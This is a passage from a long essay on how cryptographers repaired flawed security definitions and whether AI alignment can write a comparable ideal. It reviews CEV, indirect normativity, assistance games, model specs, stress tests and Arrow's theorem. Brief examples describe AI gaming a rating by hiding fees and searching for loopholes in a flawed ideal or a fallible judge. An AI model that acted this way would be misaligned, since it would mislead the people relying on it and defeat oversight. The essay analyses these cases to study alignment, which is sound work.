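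In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung proposed a version that lets the attacker request decryptions only before the challenge. In 1991, nine years after the original definition, Rackoff and Daniel Simon also allowed requests afterwards. The practical need for this change became clear in 1998, when Daniel Bleichenbacher described an attack on the encryption that web servers then used. An attacker who had recorded a session could send the server about a million altered ciphertexts, note which ones produced an error message, and work out the session's secret.

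Cryptographers came to agree on the stronger game, and in 2005 Patil called it one of the most common definitions. This agreement didn't show that semantic security was a mistake. The blog post *Psst---It's The Definition* says Goldwasser and Micali won the Turing Award mainly for creating the "right" definition, though it adds that the definition needed some work afterwards. That work gave the attacker more power but kept the same question of what he can learn about the message.

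### Digital signatures and the stolen key

Goldwasser, Micali and Ronald Rivest published a good game for digital signatures, a forgery contest, as early as 1988. But Canetti's substitution theorem needs an ideal functionality, and he published one for signatures in 2001. In *Universally Composable Signatures, Certification and Authentication* (2003), Canetti corrected flaws in that functionality and in later versions, and remarked that writing one well "is not a trivial task".

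Canetti's lecture slides for the MIT course *Selected Topics in Cryptography* go through several failed drafts of an ideal functionality for signatures. In the obvious draft, the functionality records each message that the signer signs and answers yes when somebody asks about a recorded message. This draft contains no public key or signatures, so any protocol that matched it would also have to deliver them to everyone who wants to check a message, which a signature scheme does not do.

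Another draft gives the signer a random public key and a random string as the signature on each message. It later accepts a signature only if it has recorded that exact string with that message. If an attacker takes over the signer's computer and copies the private key, he can sign a new message without involving the functionality. A real verifier accepts this signature, but the functionality rejects it because it has no record of it, which in effect requires a stolen key to be useless. An observer can therefore tell the real setting from the ideal one whichever scheme is in use, so no scheme realizes this ideal.

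Canetti then loosened the ideal. The attacker chooses what keys and signatures look like, the functionality rejects any message that an honest signer never signed, and the attacker decides the remaining cases. This was too loose, because a dishonest signer could have the same signature on a contract accepted in March and rejected in April, which let her get out of anything she had signed. To prevent this, the functionality has to record each answer and repeat it whenever the same question comes up. Canetti raised one more problem, about a verifier who has the wrong key, before arriving at a version with three rules.

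Mistakes like these also got into print. Canetti and Tal Rabin had proposed a signature functionality and claimed that every scheme secure in the 1988 game realizes it. Backes and Hofheinz (2003), in *How to Break and Repair a Universally Composable Signature Functionality*, proved that no scheme does. Canetti had submitted his own corrections two days before they submitted their paper, and he revised them again in 2004. In 2005 Patil, whom Canetti and Rivest supervised, found further problems when a protocol uses the ideal functionalities for signatures and encryption together, and he redefined both.

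The repair therefore took between two and four years, depending on when one considers it finished. There is good evidence that the separate repairs converged on the same schemes, which cryptographers already regarded as secure. Backes and Hofheinz proved that a scheme realizes their functionality exactly when it is secure in the 1988 game, and Canetti proved the same of his three rules. Nobody had changed their mind about what a forgery was, and the drafts went wrong over stolen keys and inconsistent answers, which the short description of a signature leaves out.

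### Ballot privacy

The ideal for a secret ballot fits in one sentence: collect all the votes, then compute and announce the result. Bernhard, Cortier and colleagues describe it this way in *SoK*, a 2015 survey. They add that proofs against this ideal are hard to carry out, and that they knew of none for Helios, an online voting system already used in real elections. Many researchers had written security games instead. The survey covers definitions from twelve papers and finds none satisfactory. It classes the definitions in four papers as too weak, in one as too strong, and in seven as too limited.

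Part of the difficulty is that the result itself can reveal votes. If every vote goes to the same candidate, everyone knows how everyone voted. The voting system isn't at fault for that, so a definition has to allow what the result reveals and forbid the system from revealing anything more. Rogaway considers this a common pattern in cryptographic definitions, which state what nobody can avoid and then require that nothing else significant happens.

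In the oldest game in the survey, from 1986, an attacker tries to detect whether two voters have swapped their votes. This is too limited for an election in which voters give a candidate 0, 1 or 2 points. Scores of 0 and 2 produce the same total as 1 and 1, so the result doesn't reveal which pair the voters chose. But swapping votes can't turn one pair into the other, so a scheme that did reveal the pair could still meet the definition.

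Josh Benaloh later let the game compare any two sets of honest votes that lead to the same result. Suppose an election announces only the winner, and candidate A wins ties. In one case two honest voters both choose A, and in the other they split between A and B. A wins either way, so the game permits the comparison. The attacker now casts a vote for B. A then wins the first case by two votes to one, and B wins the second by the same margin, so the attacker can use the announcement to distinguish them. Even a trusted party who counted the votes in secret would fail this game.

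A game from 2012 for defining vote privacy has the opposite defect, because a scheme that publishes every vote can satisfy it. Voting systems often publish a proof that the count is correct. The game runs an election with either the real votes or substitutes, and the attacker has to say which. The real result is announced in both cases, and in the substitute election an algorithm that knows the real votes fakes the proof. Bernhard and colleagues take a secure scheme and attach a list of how everyone voted to its proof. The algorithm can attach the same list in the substitute election, so the attacker can't tell the two apart and the scheme counts as private. A 2013 definition fixed this but was too strong, because no system whose result voters can verify could satisfy it.

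Another game from 2013 allows Mallory to copy Alice's encrypted ballot and cast it as her own. With three voters, the candidate who gets at least two votes is Alice's choice. Véronique Cortier and Ben Smyth had already carried out this attack on a version of Helios that would still have counted as private under that game.

Bernhard and colleagues propose a new game and show that it handles all their counterexamples. They also found that a scheme can pass the game even if its count discards the first ballot whenever that ballot is a vote for 1, which can reveal the first voter's choice through the result. They therefore also require that the result follow from the votes cast and that honest voters' ballots be valid. A scheme that passes the game and meets both requirements realizes the one-sentence ideal.

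The 2015 definition came 29 years after the first game and still didn't settle the matter. It assumes an honest ballot box. *Fifty Shades of Ballot Privacy* (Cortier, Lallemand and Warinschi, 2020) lets the attacker tamper with the public board that displays the ballots, and gives a spectrum of definitions matched to a family of ideal functionalities. The one-sentence ideal also may not cover the property, which many people want, that a voter cannot prove how she voted, so that nobody can buy her vote or force her to cast it a certain way. Rogaway doubted in 2004 that the choice of an ideal voting protocol would capture this. Experts seem to have agreed readily about each broken definition, but they have not settled on a single ideal.

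### A coin toss that nobody can make fair

The two-line ideal for a coin toss has never needed correcting, but no protocol for two parties can achieve it. In Blum's protocol, Alice learns the result first and can refuse to open her commitment. Suppose Bob needs a result anyway and tosses his own coin whenever she refuses. If Alice wants a 1, she opens the commitment only when the result is 1. Bob then gets a 1 with probability ½ + ½ · ½ = ¾.

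More rounds of messages can reduce this advantage, but Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that they can't remove it. In any protocol with *r* rounds, one of the parties can bias the coin by an amount of order 1/*r*.

Let each round consist of a message from Alice and a reply from Bob. At every point, each party has a bit that they would output if the other quit. Let *a*ᵢ be Alice's bit after she has received *i* messages, and *b*ᵢ Bob's after he has received *i*. Before any messages are sent, the two bits are independent, so if both are fair they agree with probability ½. (If one party's bit isn't fair, the other party can exploit this by quitting at the start.) After *r* rounds the bits always agree. The probability of agreement therefore rises by ½ over 2*r* messages, so at least one message raises it by 1/(4*r*) or more.

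Suppose it is Alice's message number *i* + 1, which changes Bob's bit from *b*ᵢ to *b*ᵢ₊₁. She already knows *a*ᵢ. If she wants Bob to output 1, she looks at *a*ᵢ. If it is 1, she sends the message and then quits, and if it is 0, she quits without sending it. If she wants a 0, she does the same with 0 and 1 exchanged. The two plans' chances of success add up to

1 + Pr[*a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ₊₁] − Pr[*a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ] ≥ 1 + 1/(4*r*),

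so at least one plan works with probability ½ + 1/(8*r*) or more. If the crucial message is Bob's, he can do the same to Alice.

With 100 rounds, someone can make the coin land their way at least 50.125% of the time. That may be good enough when little is at stake, but cryptographers want a negligible bias. A bias of 1/(8*r*) is not negligible, because an efficient protocol can only have polynomially many rounds. Getting the bias down to 2⁻⁴⁰ would take about 137 billion rounds.

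Cryptographers responded by weakening the ideal. The ideal in Lindell's proof, which lets Alice quit once she has seen the result, is known as *security with abort*. It is adequate only if Bob can walk away from a failed toss. *Partial fairness*, which Dov Gordon and Jonathan Katz defined in 2010, keeps the fair trusted party but tolerates a larger error. An observer may distinguish the real protocol from the ideal with an advantage of up to 1/*p*, where the designer picks the polynomial *p*. In 2009, Tal Moran, Naor and Gil Segev showed that a protocol can reduce the bias to order 1/*r*, so Cleve's bound is the best possible up to a constant.

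The ideal of a fair coin was precise, so Cleve could prove that every protocol falls short of it, and later researchers could measure by how much. Neither task required anyone to reconsider what a fair coin is.

### How cryptographers judge a definition

First attempts at a definition are often wrong, so cryptographers need a way to recognize a good one. *Let Attackers Program Ideal Models* (Jaeger, 2023) suggests three questions. Does the definition meaningfully model real-world use? Is it strong enough to prove larger systems built on it secure? Is it weak enough that schemes which "should be" secure satisfy it? The signature ideal that no scheme could realize was too strong, and the ballot game that let a scheme publish every vote was too weak.

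Jaeger applies these questions to definitions that he and Nirvan Tyagi published in 2020, for encryption when an attacker steals some users' keys partway through. Under most definitions that cryptographers consider correct, a scheme that is secure for one user is also secure for many, and the proof is routine. Jaeger couldn't find such a proof for the 2020 definitions. He had no counterexample, but he took the failure as a warning and changed the definitions until the proof went through.

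Rogaway adds that people can best evaluate a definition in retrospect, by how many researchers use it and whether they say interesting things with it. He also thinks that choices without a strong intuition behind them are usually wrong. Use is an imperfect test, because researchers can agree on a definition of something nobody needs. He suspects this has happened with a popular kind of protocol in which Alice learns only that Bob was present a moment ago. Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, insists that people invent definitions rather than discover them. If so, wide agreement may partly reflect a community's habits. The equivalence proofs for signatures are better evidence, because their correctness doesn't depend on those habits.

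### Could alignment repair its definitions in the same way?

The argument against carrying the method over to alignment assumes that writing the definition is the easy part of cryptography. Historically, this is wrong, so perhaps alignment researchers, like cryptographers, should start with a bad definition and improve it.

But cryptographers had two advantages in improving their ideals. The ideals were usually short, even if the frameworks around them were not, so a critic could read one in full and look for gaps. When a critic found a gap, other experts could recognize it as one. For example, nobody seems to have answered Bernhard and colleagues by arguing that a voting scheme can publish everyone's vote and still be private.

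Some counterexamples in alignment are just as clear. Hardly anyone would call the bakery's AI aligned if it raised its rating by hiding late fees, or call an agent aligned if it sent only harmful messages to its permitted contacts. We can find counterexamples like these without already having a good definition, and they can rule out a bad one.

The flood case is harder to judge. Suppose a proposed ideal has the AI pay the flour mill before it pays the staff. Whether this counts against the ideal depends on the mill's finances and the owner's insurance, and the owner and her staff might disagree even if they knew all the facts. Cryptographers rarely face this problem, because they choose tasks where people mostly agree on what counts as failure. When people dispute whether a case is a counterexample, they can't use it to decide how to revise the definition.

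This also makes convergence less likely. The repairs to the signature functionality converged because they were all attempts to describe the same thing. The owner, the staff and the mill would be describing different things, so each might arrive at an excellent rule for months when money is short and the three rules could still conflict. Ballot privacy may be the closest case in cryptography. Researchers agreed about the flaws there but still produced a family of ideals to suit different elections. Alignment might also end up with a separate ideal for each user or task, but then someone would have to decide which ideal applies when an AI's actions affect several people.

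Alignment also differs from cryptography in who finds the mistakes in a definition. Most of the broken voting definitions failed on paper, when a researcher invented a strange scheme that satisfied the definition but shouldn't have. An AI trained to score well on a flawed ideal is itself searching for ways to satisfy it, so it might find a similar loophole before a critic does.

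## How far have attempts to write an ideal for AI behaviour got?

A definition can improve only after someone writes a draft for others to criticise. Alignment researchers have written several since 2004, and AI companies now publish their own. We can ask whether a computer with unlimited computing power could run each draft as an ideal functionality, and whether people would want an AI that matched it.

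### What people would want on reflection

The best-known early draft is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), by a co-founder of MIRI. It describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this corrected wish Fred's *volition*.

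The idea helps in the case of the bakery's flood. The owner left no instructions for a flood, but she would probably have a definite view if she knew whether her insurer would cover the wages and how close the mill was to bankruptcy. An AI that knew these facts could try to work out what her view would be.

Yudkowsky wants to correct for motives that people reject in themselves, as well as for ignorance. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he did, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The full proposal is that an AI should act on the wishes humanity would have "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. It should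 act only as far as those wishes agree, and should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about one particular future. If the wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

As an ideal functionality, Yudkowsky's proposal would take in a description of people's brains and the relevant facts, and output their shared volition. He calls the procedure that would produce this output the *dynamic* and describes it as "something complicated", but he doesn't write one. He also warns that calling a result someone's volition doesn't make it so, since someone could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves, and call the result Fred's volition. Without a written dynamic, even an unlimited computer would have nothing to run, so the proposal fails MIRI's test just as "do what she would want"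 does.

Anyone writing the dynamic would have to decide how much Fred learns, in what order, and whom he talks to. Different choices could produce Freds who want different things. Yudkowsky hopes a rough first version will be enough for the AI to find out which version people would prefer. But he accepts that even the rough version must be precise enough to run, and that different starting points might lead to different final versions. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values do not converge as one of the proposal's main problems.

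Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete two days after writing it. He had confused a procedure for finding out what people want the future to be like with a description of a future they might enjoy living in.

### A precise definition that nobody can compute

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) sets out a draft ideal that a computer with unlimited computing power could run. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through a process that would work it out. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, his draft gave the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think that he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

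The construction, which *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes, goes roughly as follows:

1. Define a mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. Define an environment in which the modeled person spends centuries thinking about what is good.
3. Let U be the utility function that the person arrives at.

The AI then tries to maximise the expected value of U. Nobody has to carry out the deliberation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but far too large to find by counting. Mathematicians can still estimate it using the prime number theorem, which implies that about one in 9 × 10²⁹ of the numbers in that range is prime. The hope is that an AI could similarly estimate U by reasoning about what the person would conclude.

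In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano uses a shorter version, where U(*w*) is how good he would judge a world *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection. He also considers rating the AI's actions instead of worlds, but leaves open whether this would be satisfactory.

This U would fill the gap that ARC's researcher described when he asked for "something to align to", and it passes MIRI's test. But a precise definition can pick out the wrong thing. If the brain model is the simplest program that reproduces a set of recordings of the owner's brain, it could match every recording and still behave quite unlike her after a century alone. Even a perfect copy might go mad, or reason its way to a bad theory of ethics and never find the mistake. In each case U would still be well defined, and an AI that maximized it would match the ideal exactly.

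This would also be hard to detect. Bernhard and colleagues could show that a ballot definition was broken because they could work out which schemes satisfied it. Nobody can work out what a person would conclude after centuries of thought, so critics can criticise the construction but can't check its conclusions.

A proof would be difficult even if U were right. The proof for the secure channel turns an observer who notices the encrypted zeros into an efficient program that breaks the encryption, and that program has to run the ideal functionality. If the functionality takes centuries to answer, the program isn't efficient, and the proof can't rule out such an observer.

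Christiano later changed the construction, partly because the 2012 version relied on hypothetical people in circumstances very unlike ours, who might reach bad conclusions. He was also unsure that a powerful AI could reason about such an abstract definition. In the newer version, the judges are people who might actually live in the future that the AI brings about, under its protection, and they say what they want for their own world. The AI should find such people easier to predict. But they may have a reason to hide any regrets about their past, because admitting them could lead the AI to choose a different future in which they would never exist.

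### A goal the AI has to infer

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed that an AI should start out unsure what people want and learn it from their behavior. They modeled this as a game between a human and an AI who share one reward, although only the human knows what it is. Researchers now call it an *assistance game*. Both players try to maximize

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜᴴ, *a*ₜᴬ; θ) ].

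Here *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, *a*ₜᴴ and *a*ₜᴬ are the human's and the AI's actions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. R is the reward, and θ stands for whatever the human wants. The AI knows the function R but not θ. It begins with a probability for each possible θ and updates as it watches the human:

P(θ | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | θ) · P(θ).

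Suppose the bakery's AI has learned from the owner's past payments that she would put wages before the mill with probability 0.7. The right choice has a value of 10, the wrong one has a value of −20, and asking her reduces the value by 1 because it takes time. Paying the wages has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and paying the mill has 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11. Asking first and then choosing correctly has a value of 10 − 1 = 9. The AI therefore asks, or pays the wages if it can't reach her.

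The game gives the AI a reason to consult people without needing a special rule, and it defines what the AI should do when nobody answers. It also translates easily into cryptographic terms. The ideal functionality could take θ from the owner as input, then choose the action with the highest expected reward for that θ.

But the owner can't hand over θ. She has opinions, habits and a record of past payments, but no parameter that fixes how good every possible outcome is. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues assume that such a parameter exists and that the human knows it. The rest of their theory is about how an AI should behave given this assumption, so it presupposes the ideal that a proof of alignment would need.

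Many other approaches also assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that both inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behavior, and training on human ratings make this assumption. Yudkowsky objected in 2004 that human psychology isn't based on utility functions, so using them guarantees some mismatch with the decisions people make.

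Even if θ exists, behavior may not reveal it. Suppose the owner often pays the mill late. She may not care much about the mill, or she may care but be forgetful. To tell these apart, the AI needs to know how likely she is to pay late under each θ, so somebody has to supply a model of her mistakes. In an extreme case, no amount of watching will help, because someone who always picks the best action for a goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always picks the worst action for it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve this problem.

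The AI also asks only while it is unsure. In the example, it would stop asking once it was more than about 97% confident, because a 3% chance of losing 30 points is a smaller expected loss than asking. This is harmless if the AI is right. But if what the owner wants isn't among the possibilities the AI started with, it may grow confident in the best of the wrong ones and stop consulting her.

### Writing the ideal in prose

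AI companies have products to release now, so they describe good behavior in ordinary language. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Companies use these documents in training, for instance by having another model judge answers against them.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for requests that these documents fail to settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They then had language models write requests for which no answer could fully serve both values in a pair. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs. The models also wrote versions in which the user leaned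 strongly toward one of the two values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, of which Zhang and colleagues identified 300,000 as sufficiently different from one another.

Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each scenario and value, Claude 4 Opus wrote out a range of possible answers, from 0 for those most opposed to the value to 6 for those most in favor, and a model then matched the real answers to this scale. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as

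*D* = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2),

where SD is the standard deviation across models. If *D* is at least 1.5, some two models must be at least 3 points apart, for example with one neutral and the other as favorable as possible. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of the scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

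Models from different companies might disagree because the companies want different things, so Zhang and colleagues looked at five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the same Model Spec. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the whole document and decided whether each model's answers complied with it. In 1,000 random scenarios, a majority of the judges found that all five answers failed to comply 1.1% of the time. The figure rose to 5.1% in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, and to 9.7% where they disagreed most. When five very different answers all fail, it may be that no answer could comply.

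Some of these failures look like contradictions. The Model Spec requires models to assume that users have good intentions, and it also restricts dangerous information. When a user asks for something with both a legitimate research use and a harmful one, helping violates the restriction and refusing violates the instruction to assume good intentions. In other cases, the problem is a vague term. When models were asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one answer emphasized fairness and another emphasized the market. The judges found that both violated the requirement of an objective point of view, but it isn't clear what an objective answer would have been.

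No system can satisfy a contradictory rule, just as none could satisfy Canetti's draft in which stolen signing keys were useless. The document can also be too weak. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defense, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. All five passed the compliance check, even though some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternative.

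The judges often disagreed about what the rules required. Each pair gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One request was for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The model supplied one, and o3 found no violation because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the rule about factual accuracy. The document alone doesn't settle the case, as an ideal functionality would have to.

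These percentages aren't rates for everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues designed every scenario to force a conflict. The judges were language models, so some of their disagreements may be mistakes, although the researchers checked them and attributed most to real differences of interpretation. When all five models fail, the document may not be at fault. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Under the Model Spec, models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion, and one of its examples shows a model writing a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between this guidance and the document's commitment to facts, but the document might be clear enough and the five models might not have followed it.

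OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, in which it mostly explains its reasons and asks Claude to use judgment, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. This may well work better than more rules in cases like the flood, but it moves the document further from an ideal functionality, because two sensible readers could judge the same case differently and both comply.

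Like Bernhard and colleagues' strange voting schemes, this kind of stress test is still useful because it produces specific cases in which the text fails. An editor can fix many of them by ranking two principles or adding an example.

### A specification the model has already learned

Perhaps nobody has to write the ideal, because language models have already absorbed it from human writing. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) makes a careful version of this claim. He distinguishes an AI that merely understands what people value from a function that people can consult about how good an outcome is. The AI could still lie about human values or say nothing, but the function would be a specification.

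Barnett argues that people at MIRI expected such a function to be hard to get. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the story of Mickey Mouse enchanting a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom follows the order literally and floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. The MIRI-associated wiki Arbital described the ideal solution as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and outputs what we truly value. It added that, as of 2017, critics had immediately shot down every formal proposal for a rule that would learn this from evidence.

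GPT-4, though, usually did what people meant. It also gave reasonable answers to moral questions, and Barnett judged that it could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an average person. He expected that programmers would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answer as an adequate value function. He didn't claim that the problem was completely solved, or that GPT-4 cared about human values. Models have improved a lot since, which makes his claim about ordinary cases more convincing.

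Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting an AI to want those things, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because there is more to get right. Soares has long said that most of the alignment problem is getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. Barnett summarises their view, in what he admits is a caricature, as saying that this is 99% of the problem and choosing the right goal is the other 1%.

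That is almost the reverse of Aaronson's suggestion that the formalization might be 90% of the problem. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a perfect specification would leave most of the work undone, and would achieve less than is assumed in the argument against importing cryptography's method. But their reply doesn't refute Barnett's claim that a specification may exist, and a specification can serve as a standard even for an AI that doesn't yet meet it.

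Another reply in the same discussion was that a program could also "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good", which nobody thinks would solve much of alignment. Others answered that the comparison is unfair, because a stranger on the phone knows little about the decision and is too slow to consult about every step, while a language model built into an AI could follow the AI's whole line of thought. That is a real advantage, but the example still shows that a short and precise specification can be nearly worthless, because its value depends on whether the answers are right in the cases where the AI relies on them.

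Those cases may be unusual, because an AI that tries to score well will look for them. Suppose a model judges plans for the bakery correctly except for one in 1,000, which is harmful but gets the highest score of all. If the AI proposes a single plan at random, the chance of harm is 0.1%. If it generates 5,000 plans independently and carries out the one with the highest score, the chance of harm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The model judges plans equally accurately in both cases, but searching through more plans makes its rare mistake the usual result. A more capable AI might search millions of plans. One commenter on Barnett's post said he would be more optimistic if developers could make models that nobody can trick into breaking their rules, without extra filters on inputs and outputs.

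The defense that a judge only needs to be about as good as a person therefore depends on how hard the AI searches. People make such mistakes too, but usually nobody tries thousands of proposals on them to find one.

If the ideal is defined by asking a language model, it also depends on which model is asked. In the scenarios that Zhang and colleagues constructed, the twelve models diverged on tens of thousands of requests. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini models prioritised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok prioritised efficiency.

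Part of the disagreement with Barnett is about what the ideal is for. He takes the judgments of ordinary people as the standard, and regards extrapolated volition as something to hope for rather than the minimum needed to avoid disaster. Someone who wants a standard for an AI that will shape the distant future may find ordinary judgment inadequate, because people have been badly wrong about morality before. Yudkowsky gives racial segregation as an example, and wonders what we accept now that will horrify later generations.

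### Whose ideal?

Even a complete account of what each person wants would not settle what an AI should do for all of them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a common answer, that the AI should maximize the satisfaction of people's aggregate preferences. This requires a way to aggregate them, and a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits the options.

Suppose the bakery also owes rent during the flood, and three parties rank the bills by which the AI should pay first:

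- The owner prefers rent, then wages, then the mill.
- The staff prefer wages, then the mill, then rent.
- The mill prefers the mill, then rent, then wages.

Wages beat the mill, the mill beats rent, and rent beats wages, each by two votes to one. Majority voting produces a cycle, so no bill ranks first.

We might look for a better rule, and ask that it meet five conditions:

1. It works for any rankings people might have.
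2. It produces one consistent ranking of the bills, possibly with ties.
3. If everyone prefers one bill to another, so does the result.
4. How the result ranks two bills depends only on how people rank those two.
5. It treats all people alike and all bills alike.

No rule can meet all five conditions. Conditions 4 and 5 require the rule to treat every two-to-one split the same way. If the majority's choice wins, we get the circle above, and if the minority's choice wins, we get the same circle in reverse. That leaves counting a two-to-one split as a tie. Suppose two of the parties rank wages first, the mill second and rent last, while the third ranks rent first, wages second and the mill last. Wages tie with rent and rent ties with the mill, so for the ranking to be consistent, wages must tie with the mill. But everyone prefers wages to the mill, so a tie violates condition 3.

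Arrow proved that the conditions are still impossible to meet together even if condition 5 is replaced with a much weaker one, that no single person's ranking always decides the result. His proof applies when there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more people. An ideal functionality that combined people's rankings of outcomes would face the same limit, however much computing power it had.

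Each way round the theorem gives up one of its assumptions. The most popular is to take into account how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out. Suppose the owner values paying the rent at 10, wages at 6 and the mill at 0. The staff value wages at 10, the mill at 5 and rent at 0, and the mill values being paid itself at 10, rent at 2 and wages at 0. The totals are 16 for wages, 15 for the mill and 12 for rent, so wages win. But if we double the mill's numbers because it may go bankrupt, the mill wins with 25. We can't work out which scale is right from the mill's own choices, because doubling all its numbers leaves them unchanged, so someone has to decide how to compare one party's gain with another's.

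Yudkowsky needs such a comparison too. He writes that a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might be outweighed by a strong and clear one held by 10%. He also has the AI act only where people's wishes largely agree, which leaves it fewer conflicts to settle. This is attractive when inaction is safe, but in the flood case the bills are due whether or not the parties agree.

Majority voting can work when people's preferences are orderly enough. Suppose the AI can divide the money and the only question is what share should go to wages. If each party prefers shares closer to its own favorite, the middle favorite beats every alternative in a majority vote. With the mill at 0%, the owner at 60% and the staff at 100%, 60% wins. This avoids the circle by giving up condition 1, which is possible only because the parties disagree along a single dimension.

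Another option is to let one person decide. This may be reasonable when an AI handles a bakery's bills, since the money is the owner's and the law already protects her staff. AI companies do something similar when they rank instructions from the company, the business using the model and the user. Letting one person decide is much harder to defend when an AI's decisions affect people who never agreed to let someone else choose for them.

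## What can be proved when the ideal is left as a parameter?

Someone who can't write down the ideal can leave it as a parameter and prove theorems that hold for any choice of that parameter. Cryptographers often write such *parametric definitions*. For example, Canetti's ideal for a secure channel leaks *l*(*m*) about a message *m*, and each designer chooses the function *l*. In alignment, the parameter stands for "good behavior" and is usually either a *predicate*, meaning a yes-or-no test of an output, or a judge who gives the verdict instead.

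Leaving the ideal as a parameter lets researchers prove theorems before anyone has settled what good behavior is. How much those theorems are worth depends on whether someone can specify the ideal, and on what they specify.

### A predicate that nobody can compute

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, by Federico Villa of ETH Zurich and four colleagues, applies this approach to language models and the agents built from them. Villa and colleagues hold that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose AI. An answer can be correct but useless, as when a user asks which meeting is her next one and the AI replies that it is the one after her current meeting.

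Villa and colleagues therefore assume a predicate φ that they say nobody can implement. φ(prompt, context, result) is 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. The context is whatever else the AI receives, such as the developer's instructions or a document it has looked up. A definition can use a test that no program could carry out, because the referee in a security game exists only in the definition. The test also doesn't have to be a good one. They note that if a company wants its AI to tell people that elephants can fly, an answer saying so meets the company's objectives.

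Their first game measures *completeness*, which is how well the AI does when nobody is attacking it:

1. The developer trains the AI on data from the available sources.
2. An efficient algorithm, which can read the same sources but not the trained model, picks a prompt and a context.
3. The AI answers, and it passes if φ is 1.

The AI is *p*-complete if it passes with probability at least *p* whichever efficient algorithm picks the prompt.

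In the security game, an attacker picks the prompt and tries to make φ come out as 0. Depending on the powers that the definition grants, the attacker may also inspect the model, query it, alter its training data, or insert text into the context. Since a *p*-complete AI may already fail with probability 1 − *p*, Villa and colleagues subtract this from the attacker's score:

Adv = Pr[the attacker wins] − (1 − *p*).

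The AI is secure to within ε if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε.

An attacker who controls all the training data could teach the AI that elephants can fly and then ask it about elephants. No system could resist that, so it doesn't count as a win in the game. A second predicate, ψ, determines which attacks are trivial in this way. Villa and colleagues say what ψ should depend on (how the attacker changed the data, and the final prompt and answer), but they don't define it. Both predicates therefore still have to be defined, and ψ isn't easy either. If an attacker changes one training document in a thousand, people could reasonably disagree about whether a good system should have withstood the attack.

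Completeness is also more demanding than it sounds, because "any efficient algorithm" includes a program that always asks the same question. If an AI reliably gets that question wrong, its *p* is 0, even if it answers every other question correctly.

Suppose φ is "complies with OpenAI's Model Spec", and there is a prompt for which every possible answer breaks at least one rule. Then no AI is *p*-complete for any *p* above 0. Zhang and colleagues' stress test suggested that such prompts may exist. The theorems would still be true for this φ, but there might be no AI for them to apply to.

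### Privacy against learning

One result from Villa and colleagues concerns a simple φ. An AI learns from *n* labeled pictures to tell cats from dogs, and φ is 1 if the AI labels a new picture correctly.

Suppose the developer also wants to keep the training data private. In a common privacy game, an attacker chooses all the training examples but one and offers two candidates for the last. The developer picks one of the two at random and trains the model. The attacker then inspects the model and guesses which candidate was used. Suppose no attacker guesses correctly with probability above ½ + ε.

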